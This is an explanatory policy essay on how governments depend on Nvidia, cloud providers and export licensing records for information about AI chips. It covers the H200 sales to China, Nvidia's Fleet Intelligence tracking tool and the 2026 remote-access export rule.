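# Governments' dependence on chipmakers and cloud providers for information about AI computing power

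## What governments want to know about AI computing power, and who holds the records

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems, together with the chips and data centres that supply it. Most of it comes from AI chips, which are processors built for the parallel arithmetic that AI needs. The best known are the data-centre chips of the American company Nvidia. Private companies design and make these chips, own most of them and rent many of them out, so they hold most of the records needed to work out where the chips are, who uses them and for what. A government that wants to control, tax, plan for or oversee AI has some documents of its own, but it largely depends on what the companies tell it for the rest.

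Governments want this information for several reasons. In the United States the most pressing is export control, which requires companies to get a government licence before sending certain goods or technology to certain foreign buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules, which have restricted sales of the strongest AI chips to China since 2022. BIS can't enforce them without some idea of where chips end up. Safety regulators want to know about very large training runs, which are an early sign of a powerful new system because the compute used to train a model is a rough guide to its abilities. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, argue that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because chips are physical and countable and very few companies can make them. Energy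 planners need to know how much electricity a new data centre will actually draw, and when. Ministries that subsidise chip factories or buy computing time for universities want to know how much capacity the country already has.

### One chip, from design to workload

Nvidia designs the H200, a powerful chip released in 2024 and since overtaken by newer ones, but does not manufacture it. According to NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), the company uses foundries (factories that make chips to other firms' designs) such as TSMC and Samsung, buys memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung, and pays contractors such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet for assembly, testing and packaging. Every handover leaves a record. Nvidia's order specifies the number of silicon wafers, the foundry logs how many it made, and the test records show how many working chips came out. Each finished unit has a serial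 number that both Nvidia and its contractor can look up. The count is most accurate at this stage, when one designer and a few suppliers know almost to the unit how many H200s exist.

Once the chip goes on sale, the records of where it goes are spread across several companies. Nvidia deals directly with some large buyers, but NVIDIA's *Business* also lists server makers, system integrators (firms that put together complete installations) and distributors among its direct customers. A server maker typically mounts eight H200s in one machine, gives the machine its own serial number and invoices the buyer. The invoice names the buyer, and the shipping papers give a delivery address. If the buyer is a distributor, it writes another invoice when it resells the machine, and the final customer's address may appear only there.

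The server ends up in a data centre, where the building and the machines often belong to different companies. When they do, the landlord keeps the lease, which sets out how much floor space and power the tenant has rented. The landlord also pays the power bill or passes it on, so it can tell how much electricity the tenant uses without knowing what the tenant computes. The tenant keeps the inventory of machines.

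That tenant is often a cloud company, which rents out chips over a network. The largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. A neocloud is a smaller company whose main business is renting out AI chips. CoreWeave and Nebius are examples, and in August 2026 NVIDIA named both, along with Google, Microsoft and Oracle, among the partners already running its newest systems. A customer opens an account, gives a name and a means of payment, and starts a workload, the job that the rented chips will do. The customer may be in another country and never sees the hardware. Afterwards, the cloud company has a billing record and a usage log of which account used the chips, how many it used, of which type, and for how many hours.

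*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) concludes that billing data and basic technical data on hardware use would probably let a provider add up the compute a customer has used and tell whether the customer was training a model or running one. Network traffic is one clue, because chips that answer users' requests need a constant internet connection to those users, while chips that train a model mostly read data stored nearby. But a provider can't learn what data went into the training, or which safety tests the customer ran, without access to the customer's own code and files, which hold the most detailed records.

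### Four questions that need different records

The chain produces four kinds of information: how many chips exist, where they are, who controls them and what they run. People tend to confuse these in argument, but an answer to one can leave the others unanswered.

Location and control are the pair most easily confused. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) describes guidance BIS issued in May 2026, which confirmed that an advanced chip needs a licence if the buyer has its headquarters or a parent company in China, wherever the buyer operates. If an inspector visits a data centre in Malaysia and finds every server at the address on the invoice, that establishes where the chips are. But whether the sale was legal depends on who owns the company that bought them, which the inspector can't learn from the server room. Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't establish who uses them,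 since the owner may rent them to someone else.

| Question | Records that companies keep | What a government has without asking them |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips exist? | Foundry orders, test results, serial numbers | Sales revenue in company filings; customs entries for goods that cross its border |
| Where are they? | Invoices, delivery addresses, data-centre inventories | Export declarations and licences; planning and grid applications |
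| Who controls them? | Sales contracts, leases, cloud accounts | Company registers, tax filings, licence applications |
| What do they run? | Usage logs, network data, the customer's own files | Little beyond what licence applicants state |

### What governments already hold

The right-hand column lists more documents than people sometimes assume, though most exist for some other purpose. "Without asking" is slightly inaccurate, because companies fill in nearly all of these forms, as the law already requires them to.

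Company filings are the easiest records to get because they are public. Nvidia reported $89.0 billion of data-centre revenue for a single quarter in its August 2026 results. Converting that figure into a number of chips requires assumptions about prices, and it also includes networking equipment. Working out where the chips went is harder still. Nvidia's *Segment Information* assigns revenue to the country where the customer has its headquarters, and many of those customers are Taiwanese manufacturers that build servers for other companies. Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwan-based customers in fiscal 2026 ultimately came from buyers in the United States and Europe, which leaves about a quarter of that revenue without a stated destination.

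Customs officials see goods as they cross a border, but their categories usually group AI servers with other computers, and they have no record of servers moved between warehouses in the same country. Tax authorities see a company's total spending on equipment. Unlike customs and tax authorities, planning offices and grid operators learn about data centres before they are built, because developers have to apply for permission and a power connection, often years ahead. The application includes the site and maximum load, but it need not specify which chips will be installed or who will rent them, and the developer may not know yet.

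Export licences give governments far more information. Until January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed it would refuse any application to sell an H200 to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips below two limits. One limit is on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its memory. The other is a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000. TPP is a chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, so a chip that performs 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second has a TPP of 16,000.

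In return for that review, BIS demands a good deal of information:

- how many units of the same chip the applicant has shipped to commercial customers in the United States, with evidence that exports to China, measured in TPP, will stay at or below half of the American total;
- confirmation that the chips are not for military use;
- a description of the buyer's physical security and of its know-your-customer procedures, the checks by which it establishes who its own customers are;
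- a list of the intended remote users in China and seven other places, or with a parent company there.

An independent laboratory in the United States must also test a sample from each shipment before the shipment leaves the country. Chips made in Asia therefore have to enter the United States first, which incurs a 25% import tariff and adds a customs entry to the file. For this one product and destination, BIS receives some information on all four questions.

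### What licensing revealed about the H200

A House Foreign Affairs subcommittee hearing on February 24, 2026, showed the value of such a file. About two months earlier, President Donald Trump had decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reports that Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove asked David Peters, the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export enforcement, about those sales. Peters answered, "My understanding is that none so far," according to Firstpost's *Shipments of Nvidia H200 AI chips to China remain stalled*.

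Few governments could say as much about any other AI chip in any other country. Peters could because a lawful sale needed a licence. According to Nvidia's annual report, the company had received a licence that month for small amounts to specific customers and had earned nothing from it, which is consistent with Peters's answer. This is reassuring, but it isn't quite independent confirmation because the agency learns of licensed sales largely from the exporter, and zero is also the easiest count to get right.

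By May about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but none had received any, according to a Reuters report summarised by Quartz (2026). Anyone who used those licences to estimate China's computing power that month would have counted roughly 750,000 chips that had not been delivered. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports". AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) adds that the department had given Congress a confidential list of applications and their status. Kessler also said that buyers had to accept inspections, but FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) points out that he did not say whether any had taken place. In November two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval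 to import them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so BIS, unlike outsiders, ought to be able to check that number against its own files.

Licensing records leave out smuggled chips, and this limit matters more than the shifting totals. At the same February hearing, the chairman, Bill Huizenga, cited a Reuters report from the night before that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, a newer and stronger Nvidia line that Chinese firms could not lawfully buy (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks*, 2026). Peters's "none" is compatible with the reported smuggling because a licensing system counts only the trade that passes through it.

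The other limit is that applicants supply the information themselves. Much of what BIS asks for concerns the Chinese buyer, and the exporter passes on what the buyer provides. In November 2026 The New York Times looked into New Matrix, a 17-month-old company with American approval to assemble H200s into servers. According to the summary in Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), reporters who went to its listed address in Beijing found an empty shell with wires hanging from the ceiling, and the property managers had no record of the firm. It was the second approved company that the newspaper couldn't find at its address. BIS answered that it carefully reviews every application for national security risks. An empty office doesn't prove that the chips were diverted, but the approval gave no indication that the office was empty. BIS has promised to confirm the accuracy of such applications routinely, but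 it has few people to do so. The written testimony of Peters (2026) describes enforcement resources as "spread thin" and gives a budget of $87 million for fiscal 2025.

### The gap, and three views of what to do about it

Economists call this situation an information asymmetry, meaning that one party to a relationship knows much more than the other. For example, a hotel knows how many guests it had last night, but a city that taxes hotel stays knows only what the hotel writes on its tax return, unless it sends somebody to count. Cloud companies similarly know more than governments about how their chips are used. Governments also often rely on AI developers' own reports, which Heim, Fist and colleagues say may not always be reliable because the incentives to obscure the results are growing.

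People disagree on the remedy. Some would rely on voluntary sharing because they think companies understand their own records best and will tell a government more, and sooner, if it hasn't forced them to. Others want the law to require regular reports from chipmakers, data-centre owners and cloud companies, so that what a government learns doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. Others want governments to build their own means of checking, through inspectors, measurements and technical methods of locating chips, because compulsory reports still rely on what companies say about themselves.

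## The case for relying on voluntary sharing by companies

Under a voluntary approach, companies decide what to tell the government beyond what existing law, such as export licensing, already requires. Few people defend this as a complete system. Chipmakers, firms that sell servers and officials who would rather avoid regulation mostly argue for it by objecting to particular rules. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made a more positive case in his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026). He called for "industry and government working in partnership" against chip smuggling and wrote that Nvidia was "firmly committed to sharing information". He also accepted that the government sets policy and that Nvidia must comply.

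### Objections to compulsory reporting

Companies employ the people who understand the hardware. Huang describes a global compliance team that evaluates potential sales, investigates customers and looks for warning signs. Nvidia also writes much of the software that runs on its chips, so it can add a new measurement to thousands of machines with an update. BIS has no comparable staff or access to the chips' software, and its enforcement budget for fiscal 2025 is about equal to two hours of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter reported in August 2026.

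That imbalance is a good reason to want Nvidia's help, but it leaves open who should decide what information the government gets. A law could require Nvidia to provide a quarterly list of shipments and leave the engineering to the company.

Cooperation can also be faster than rulemaking. The Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, a set of new limits on chip exports, in its final days in January 2025. Nvidia called it a "200+ page regulatory morass" that officials had drafted in secret, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia blasts Biden's new AI restrictions as 'misguided'*. Nvidia's tracking software went from a first public description, in December 2025, to general release in about five months.

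Still, governments can move quickly when they want to. On November 16, 2026, BIS announced a rule on remote access, which means using chips over a network without possessing them. The rule took effect three days later, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion in these countries, meaning that a controlled chip goes to a buyer, place or use that its export terms don't allow.

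The complaint about bluntness is stronger than the complaint about slowness. Ten days after the announcement, *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) relayed a report that Dell, Supermicro and other server makers had been told to suspend shipments to four of the five countries. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a regional hub in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". Rudometkin worried about "vilifying an entire region" but supported extra safeguards if they got chips to the right people. However, these costs come from a licensing rule, under which shipments wait for official approval. A duty to report shipments afterwards would not delay them.

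Nvidia's security argument dates to August 2025, when some policymakers wanted exported chips to have a kill switch, a function for disabling them remotely. The company replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them too, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). This is a serious objection to remote control of chips but a much weaker one to reporting, since a list of serial numbers and addresses doesn't give anyone access to a chip.

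Mandatory reporting could create a security risk of its own. A single record of where every advanced chip is and who rents it would help a foreign intelligence service choose which data centres to hack, and a leak would expose every company on it at once. If each company keeps its own records, a thief has to break into many places. But Nvidia's tracking software already sends data from many customers' machines to Nvidia's own cloud, so the company is building a central record too. It is unclear whether Nvidia or a government would guard such a record better, but a government register that held only quarterly counts could reveal less than Nvidia's.

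Cloud companies are also reluctant because confidentiality is part of what they sell. If a rival learned that an AI developer had rented 10,000 chips for three months, it could guess that the developer was training a new model, roughly how large the model was and when it would be ready. Many cloud companies compete with their own customers, so those customers want a promise that nobody will study their usage or pass it on. Foreign customers may also not want the US government to know how much computing they do, and a provider known for disclosing this could lose them.

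The strength of the confidentiality argument depends on what a government asks for. A customer's name, its owner and the number of chip-hours it bought are far less sensitive than its data and code, and they are the kind of business secret that tax offices routinely hold. Neoclouds may already be giving up some of this information. Faisal cites a report in The Information that Nvidia now requires them to hand over lists of their customers, with each customer's capacity needs, before it allocates any chips. Nvidia declined to comment. If the report is right, neoclouds are giving customers' names to a supplier that also serves their competitors, which makes it hard to argue that they could never give them to a regulator.

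The last main objection is that heavy reporting duties will push buyers towards foreign suppliers. Huang has made the underlying argument about sales to China, not about reporting. At a December 2025 event, recorded in CSIS's *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), he said the United States had in effect conceded the world's second-largest technology market. He said China's chip industry was doubling every year, while the industry elsewhere grew by 20 to 30 percent. He expected Chinese companies to build a complete set of AI technology at home and then export it, as Huawei had done with 5G mobile networks.

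Applied to reporting, the argument implies that a data-centre operator in Jakarta who faces forms, tracking software and inspections might buy from Huawei instead. The United States would then lose the information as well as the sale, because Huawei has no reason to tell BIS where its chips go. The risk is real if the burden is heavy enough. But Huang also told the CSIS audience that American chips were several generations ahead, so an honest buyer who switched to avoid paperwork would give up a lot of performance. Rudometkin welcomed the idea of tracking software, provided it helped customers get approved. Waiting many months for a licence seems more likely to drive buyers away than a reporting duty.

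### The White House accord

The most prominent voluntary agreement between the American government and AI companies is the "Super Intelligence" accord that President Trump and six companies signed on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the accord creates no legally binding rules.

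These commitments concern how a company supervises its own AI systems. None of the three accounts mentions a promise to give the government figures on chips, their locations or the customers who rent them, so the accord appears to add nothing to what officials know about compute. The list of participants in Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) supports this conclusion. It includes Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, but not Amazon or Microsoft, which rent out more computing power than most of those six put together. Open Magazine also reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, but that would not by itself extend it to chip records.

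### Fleet Intelligence, the main working example

Nvidia has gone furthest in the voluntary sharing of chip records, through a product called Fleet Intelligence that began as a maintenance tool. Large data centres lose time and money when chips overheat, draw too much power or run mismatched software, and Fleet Intelligence is meant to catch these faults early. Nvidia offers it free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of its data-centre chips.

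The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. According to Nvidia's technical description, the agent records power use, temperature, how busy each chip is, memory and network errors, and the versions of the software that controls the hardware. It can't change any settings, and it collects only data about the machine and its state. Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that outsiders can check what it sends. The data goes to Nvidia's cloud service, where a dashboard lists the customer's chips by site.

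The service can also check that a chip is genuine, a process called attestation:

1. The agent asks the chip for measurements of its own configuration.
2. The chip signs them with a digital certificate built into it.
3. A separate Nvidia service compares the signed measurements with the values it expects and returns a pass or a fail.

These checks run daily or on demand. Without them, someone could in principle fake a report for a chip that was no longer there. But attestation works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The H200 belongs to the older Hopper line, so the service can list an H200 in an inventory but can't confirm its identity this way.

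The service estimates a chip's location from the time signals take to travel between the chip and Nvidia's servers. PC Guide, citing Reuters, reports that this is about as accurate as locating a computer by its internet address, and Nvidia told the hardware site Wccftech that the result shows which country a chip is operating in. That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, which is often what BIS wants to know, but not to identify the building it is in.

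Of the four questions a government might ask, Fleet Intelligence helps answer how many chips an enrolled customer has and which country the chips are in. It doesn't establish who ultimately owns the customer. It also doesn't identify workloads, since a reading of 90% use looks much the same whether the chip is designing a drug or training a language model for a foreign army.

Nvidia describes the service as a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their products "for BIS audits". The chips send data to Nvidia, and customers can download reports on their chips and the integrity checks. By Nvidia's description, customers do the verifying and BIS sees the evidence later, when it audits. An official who wanted to know how many enrolled chips were currently in Thailand would probably have to ask Nvidia.

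### From optional to mandatory

When Nvidia first described the software in December 2025, it called it an "opt-in, customer-installed service" whose data the customer would manage, and said that its chips had no hardware tracking technology. The software was still optional at its general release in May 2026.

Nvidia tightened its terms in November. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported on November 6 that computing providers in the region had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. A provider could still refuse and go without that status. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it "will require" the tool for all neoclouds based outside the United States.

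The requirement was part of a larger compliance programme. Nvidia created the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to both Huang and the board, and its chief security officer now reports directly to Huang. A new vice president leads a national security team that has government experience and will deal with the intelligence agencies. The board had already set up a committee to oversee export controls. Nvidia also promised to keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery, to apply the new remote-access rule worldwide, and to support a law that would give the rule a firmer legal basis.

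Bloomberg's reporters saw this as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). The timing suggests that Nvidia was responding to pressure from Congress. The next day, House lawmakers began more than 11 hours of closed-door questioning of Huang about smuggled chips and the company's business dealings (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

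The requirement is "mandatory" only in the sense that Nvidia imposes it on its customers, and no law requires Nvidia to do so. Nvidia's ability to enforce it may be the best argument for the voluntary approach, because a company with scarce chips to allocate has leverage over a neocloud in Jakarta that BIS lacks. If the neocloud refuses, Nvidia can stop supplying it without a hearing or an appeal. But Nvidia can also relax the requirement or grant exceptions once Congress loses interest, and it has a commercial reason to do so whenever a large customer objects.

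### How many chips it covers

NVIDIA says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that the number is growing. To judge that figure, one needs the number of Nvidia chips in use, and a rough minimum follows from the $89.0 billion of quarterly data-centre revenue that the company reported in August 2026. Assume that each chip, together with its share of the networking equipment, brought in $100,000. This is a deliberately high price, chosen because it makes the number of chips small and the coverage look good:

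$89.0 billion ÷ $100,000 = 890,000 chips

On that assumption, the covered chips equal about 11% of what Nvidia sold in three months. At a more typical $50,000, the share is under 6%. Since 2022, Nvidia has been selling chips that the tool supports, so the share of all such chips now in use must be much lower, probably a few percent at most.

Comparing numbers of chips avoids any assumption about prices. Fleet Intelligence's stated coverage is smaller than the "hundreds of thousands of GPUs" (graphics processing units, Nvidia's type of AI chip) that Nvidia says it has run in its own cloud service, an experience that partly informed the tool's development. The 600,000 or so H200s that were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in November are about six times the number of chips the tool covers worldwide.

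However, the number of chips covered matters less than which chips they are. A system that covered 100,000 chips held by little-known companies in Southeast Asia would be very useful to BIS. NVIDIA names two early users, IREN and the American neocloud Lambda, whose chief scientist praises the tool for catching faults. Most customers who joined for that reason are not the ones BIS worries about.

### Why diverters stay out, and Nvidia's reply

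A company that plans to send its chips to China has a strong reason not to install software that shows which country they are in. Tom's Hardware raised this problem as soon as Nvidia published details of the opt-in version. The data would be misleading as well as incomplete, because the missing chips aren't a random sample. If honest companies enrol and smugglers don't, the dashboard will show almost every chip where it should be, however much smuggling goes on. A government that took the enrolled chips as typical would conclude that smuggling was rare.

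Nvidia's requirement that foreign neoclouds enrol every chip they own most directly addresses the weakness of optional reporting. While enrolment was optional, Nvidia could learn nothing from a chip's failure to send data, because most chips sent none. With full enrolment required, Nvidia can compare the chips that report with those it knows the neocloud received, and has reason to visit if any are missing. A smuggler could still enrol servers, pass a first check and unplug them later, but Nvidia would then see that they had stopped reporting.

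The comparison depends on Nvidia knowing what the neocloud received, which is harder when servers pass through other manufacturers and distributors. The requirement also leaves out American neoclouds and foreign companies that buy chips for their own use. A diverter could set up a foreign company of this kind, or buy unregistered servers from a reseller even if the servers alongside them are enrolled. The requirement does, however, cover the kind of business now under most suspicion. Megaspeed, the Singapore company that American officials are investigating for smuggling, was a certified Nvidia cloud provider.

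Nvidia doesn't claim that the tool is enough on its own. Huang presents it as a way to "help detect and prevent" smuggling, alongside staff who investigate customers, and the company still inspects sites. "I have come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling," he wrote, adding that the problem was too complex. According to Mollman, Huang told senators at the hearing that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it".

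Both sides can use that concession. Huang treats it as a reason for partnership, in which Nvidia contributes what it knows and the government contributes intelligence and investigative powers that no company has. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, opened the hearing by asking whether companies could hold such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight", according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). But if Nvidia can't stop smuggling alone, the government needs Nvidia's records to do its part, even when they embarrass the company.

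The hearing was an early test of the promise to share. Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, calls the answers "evasive and noncommittal" and says the affair shows the risks of "outsourcing export control enforcement to private companies". McGuire favours stricter controls, though, and a chief executive whose company is under investigation has legal reasons to be careful about giving numbers in public. Nvidia may still give investigators the figure in private, since Huang promised to cooperate with government inquiries about Megaspeed. But his written pledge didn't specify which records Nvidia would share, with which agency or by what date, so the senators couldn't hold him to a specific commitment when he didn't give them a number.

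## The case for requiring companies to report

A reporting law could specify which records companies must submit, to which agency and by when, all of which Huang's pledge left open. It could also penalise late or false reports, and it would bind companies that have promised nothing. When seven American AI companies agreed to voluntary safety standards in 2023, Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, pointed out that nobody could enforce the standards and that the rest of the industry would probably ignore them. Voluntary sharing of chip records has the same weaknesses.

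Mandatory reporting can even help an honest company that fears losing customers to a competitor that tells the government less. If every provider in the country has the same duty to report, those customers can't avoid it by switching providers unless they go abroad.

### What cloud companies would collect

Egan and Heim took their model from the know-your-customer (KYC) rules that banks must follow. American cloud companies had no such duty in 2023, even when they rented out the most advanced AI chips. A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy those chips could use them over a network, and the US government had no formal way of finding out.

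Under the proposal, a cloud provider's duties would begin when a customer used more than a total number of computing operations set by the government. The provider could calculate this total without new measurements by multiplying the chip-hours on the customer's bill by the chip's speed. Above the threshold, it would verify the customer's identity, look for signs of fraud and keep records, most of which would stay with the provider. It would report a customer only if the customer matched the government's "high-risk" profile, and the government could then order it to refuse service.

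Egan and Heim preferred a reporting requirement for cloud providers to a blanket ban on Chinese customers. Nobody can recall a chip after export, but a provider can cut off access to a rented one and can see how much the customer uses it. A ban would remove that source of information and, they argued, push China towards building its own supply. Their proposal covered only training models, not running finished ones. It also left open whether companies that train on their own chips should keep the same records. Unless they do, the scheme would miss much of the work of developers such as Google and Meta, which own large data centres and have no outside provider to check them.

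Heim, Egan and colleagues later proposed that cloud companies should act as regulatory intermediaries, private bodies that gather information, check compliance or enforce rules on a regulator's behalf. Airlines already do this when they keep security plans and passenger records, check identity documents and refuse boarding to people who break certain rules. Cloud companies would have four equivalent roles, and the proposal's examples of the work in each suggest when a government would learn something from it.

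| Role | What the cloud company does and collects | When a government would learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects buildings, networks and customers' models; keeps security logs | After a breach, if the law requires notice |
| Record keeper | Links each customer's compute use to a real person or company | In periodic statistics, or on request after an incident |
| Verifier | Checks customers' identities and some of what they state about their work | When a check contradicts what the customer told the government |
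| Enforcer | Limits or cuts off customers that break the rules | Immediately if the government gave the order, otherwise when the company reports it |

Heim and colleagues treat reporting as a separate step from record-keeping, one that happens only when a law requires it. If a cloud company keeps good records without reporting anything, an investigator who already suspects a customer can ask for that customer's file, but an official with no suspect wouldn't know which company to ask.

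### American designs from 2023 to early 2026

The United States has tried several ways of dividing the work between record keeping and reporting, including two from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to identify every foreign customer that opened an account, along with the customer's real owners. The companies would collect names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and would have to hold their foreign resellers to the same standard. They would keep these records themselves, and would have to report to the department about a customer's work only if a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious hacking.

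Heim and colleagues saw this as the start of a record-keeping role and wanted to add domestic customers who used as much computing power as the most advanced models require. Otherwise a provider would have to report a risky training run by a Canadian company but not the same run by a Californian one. The department had not issued a final rule when Biden left office in January 2025.

The other design put the duty on AI developers and on the owners of computing clusters, which are groups of chips linked to work on one task. A developer had to report any training run of more than 10^26 operations, along with its security measures and safety test results. A lower threshold of 10^23 operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences. The owner of a cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second had to report the cluster's location and total computing power.

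Converting these thresholds into chips shows how few companies they covered. Nvidia's H100, the predecessor of the H200, can perform about 989 trillion sixteen-bit operations a second. Assume that a training run achieves 40% of that peak:

10^26 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 70 million chip-hours

A developer using 25,000 H100s would pass the training threshold in about four months. The cluster threshold is about 100,000 H100s at the same precision, or about 50,000 if the owner counts eight-bit operations.

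In September 2024, BIS proposed making this reporting quarterly. Companies would tell BIS whether they had crossed a threshold or planned to within six months, and would then answer its follow-up questions. Including plans was valuable because officials would have learned of a large training run before it began. On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that the proposed rule was meant to carry out.

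Five days earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule on chip exports that also added a control on the weights of certain advanced AI models, the numbers that a model learns in training. The chip controls applied when chips were exported, and BIS would count licensed exports to many countries against a national allocation measured in total processing performance (TPP). A data-centre company could apply to be approved as a trusted buyer with its own allocation.

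The rule would have required the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to keep a running total of the computing power it had licensed for each capped country. In its published answers to companies' questions, BIS recognised that different parties might own a data centre, guard it, own the chips inside and use them, and it told the owner of the chips to apply. That suits counting hardware, but an owner's application gives less certain information about who rents the chips. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally removed it in November 2026.

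The January 2026 conditions for selling H200s to China extend further into how the chips are used, but only exporters that apply for a licence have to report. The text in the Federal Register leaves the screening of remote users to the Chinese buyer, which must have "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to stop prohibited parties from using the chips. The exporter must also show that foundries won't use capacity needed for American orders to make chips for China. Both conditions concern what other companies will do after BIS decides on the application. They remain in force but have been tested little, because few deliveries have been confirmed.

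### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, American export law gave overseas data centres little reason to ask where a cloud customer came from. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing power over a network fell outside its rules. This policy made sense when the main concern was the physical movement of equipment, but it later allowed a Chinese company to rent in Malaysia the same chips that the company could not buy.

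The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows that gap. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or passes them on abroad, now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies a "significant" volume of compute to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The bureau decides applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop, are exempt.

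In export law, to "know" something includes being aware that it is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if a company ignored warning signs or deliberately avoided them. A server maker therefore can't protect itself by not asking what its buyer will do. The rule also requires data centres, foundries and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership from the countries concerned.

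The ultimate-parent test means tracing a customer's ownership up to the final parent company. Suppose a company in Singapore rents the chips, a holding company in the Cayman Islands owns it, and a company in Beijing owns the holding company. The Singapore company counts as a Chinese customer even if all its staff and offices are in Singapore. An identity check that stopped at its certificate of registration would miss the parent in Beijing.

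The duty also continues after the sale. If a data centre takes on a Chinese customer above the threshold a year after buying its chips, its owner or operator needs a licence then. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, explains that this applies even if the company now holding the chips took no part in the original export. Data centres that already served such customers have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, 2026, to obtain a licence.

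The rule's separate licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries applies regardless of who will use the chips. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, provided the shipments are reported. According to Morrison Foerster, the exporter or whoever else transfers the chips must file the reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes them as monthly. BIS should therefore receive a licence application when a foreign company buys advanced chips for one of the five countries and a monthly report when an American company does. Together, the applications and reports could give BIS a record of nearly every lawful shipment to those countries. That would be a substantial improvement, although shipment records don't show who later rents the chips.

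The rule is in force but may change, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is taking comments on it until January 19, 2027. BIS staff did not write the text, which the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier Chinese cloud arrangements open to challenge. Congress could settle part of the legal question by enacting the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. The House has passed the bill, according to *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026).

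### What the threshold means in chips

A "significant" volume of compute is more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The number of chips follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A customer passes the threshold with its 758th H100. The same is true of the H200, which has different memory but does arithmetic at the same speed. These chips usually come eight to a server, so the customer would pass the threshold with its 95th server.

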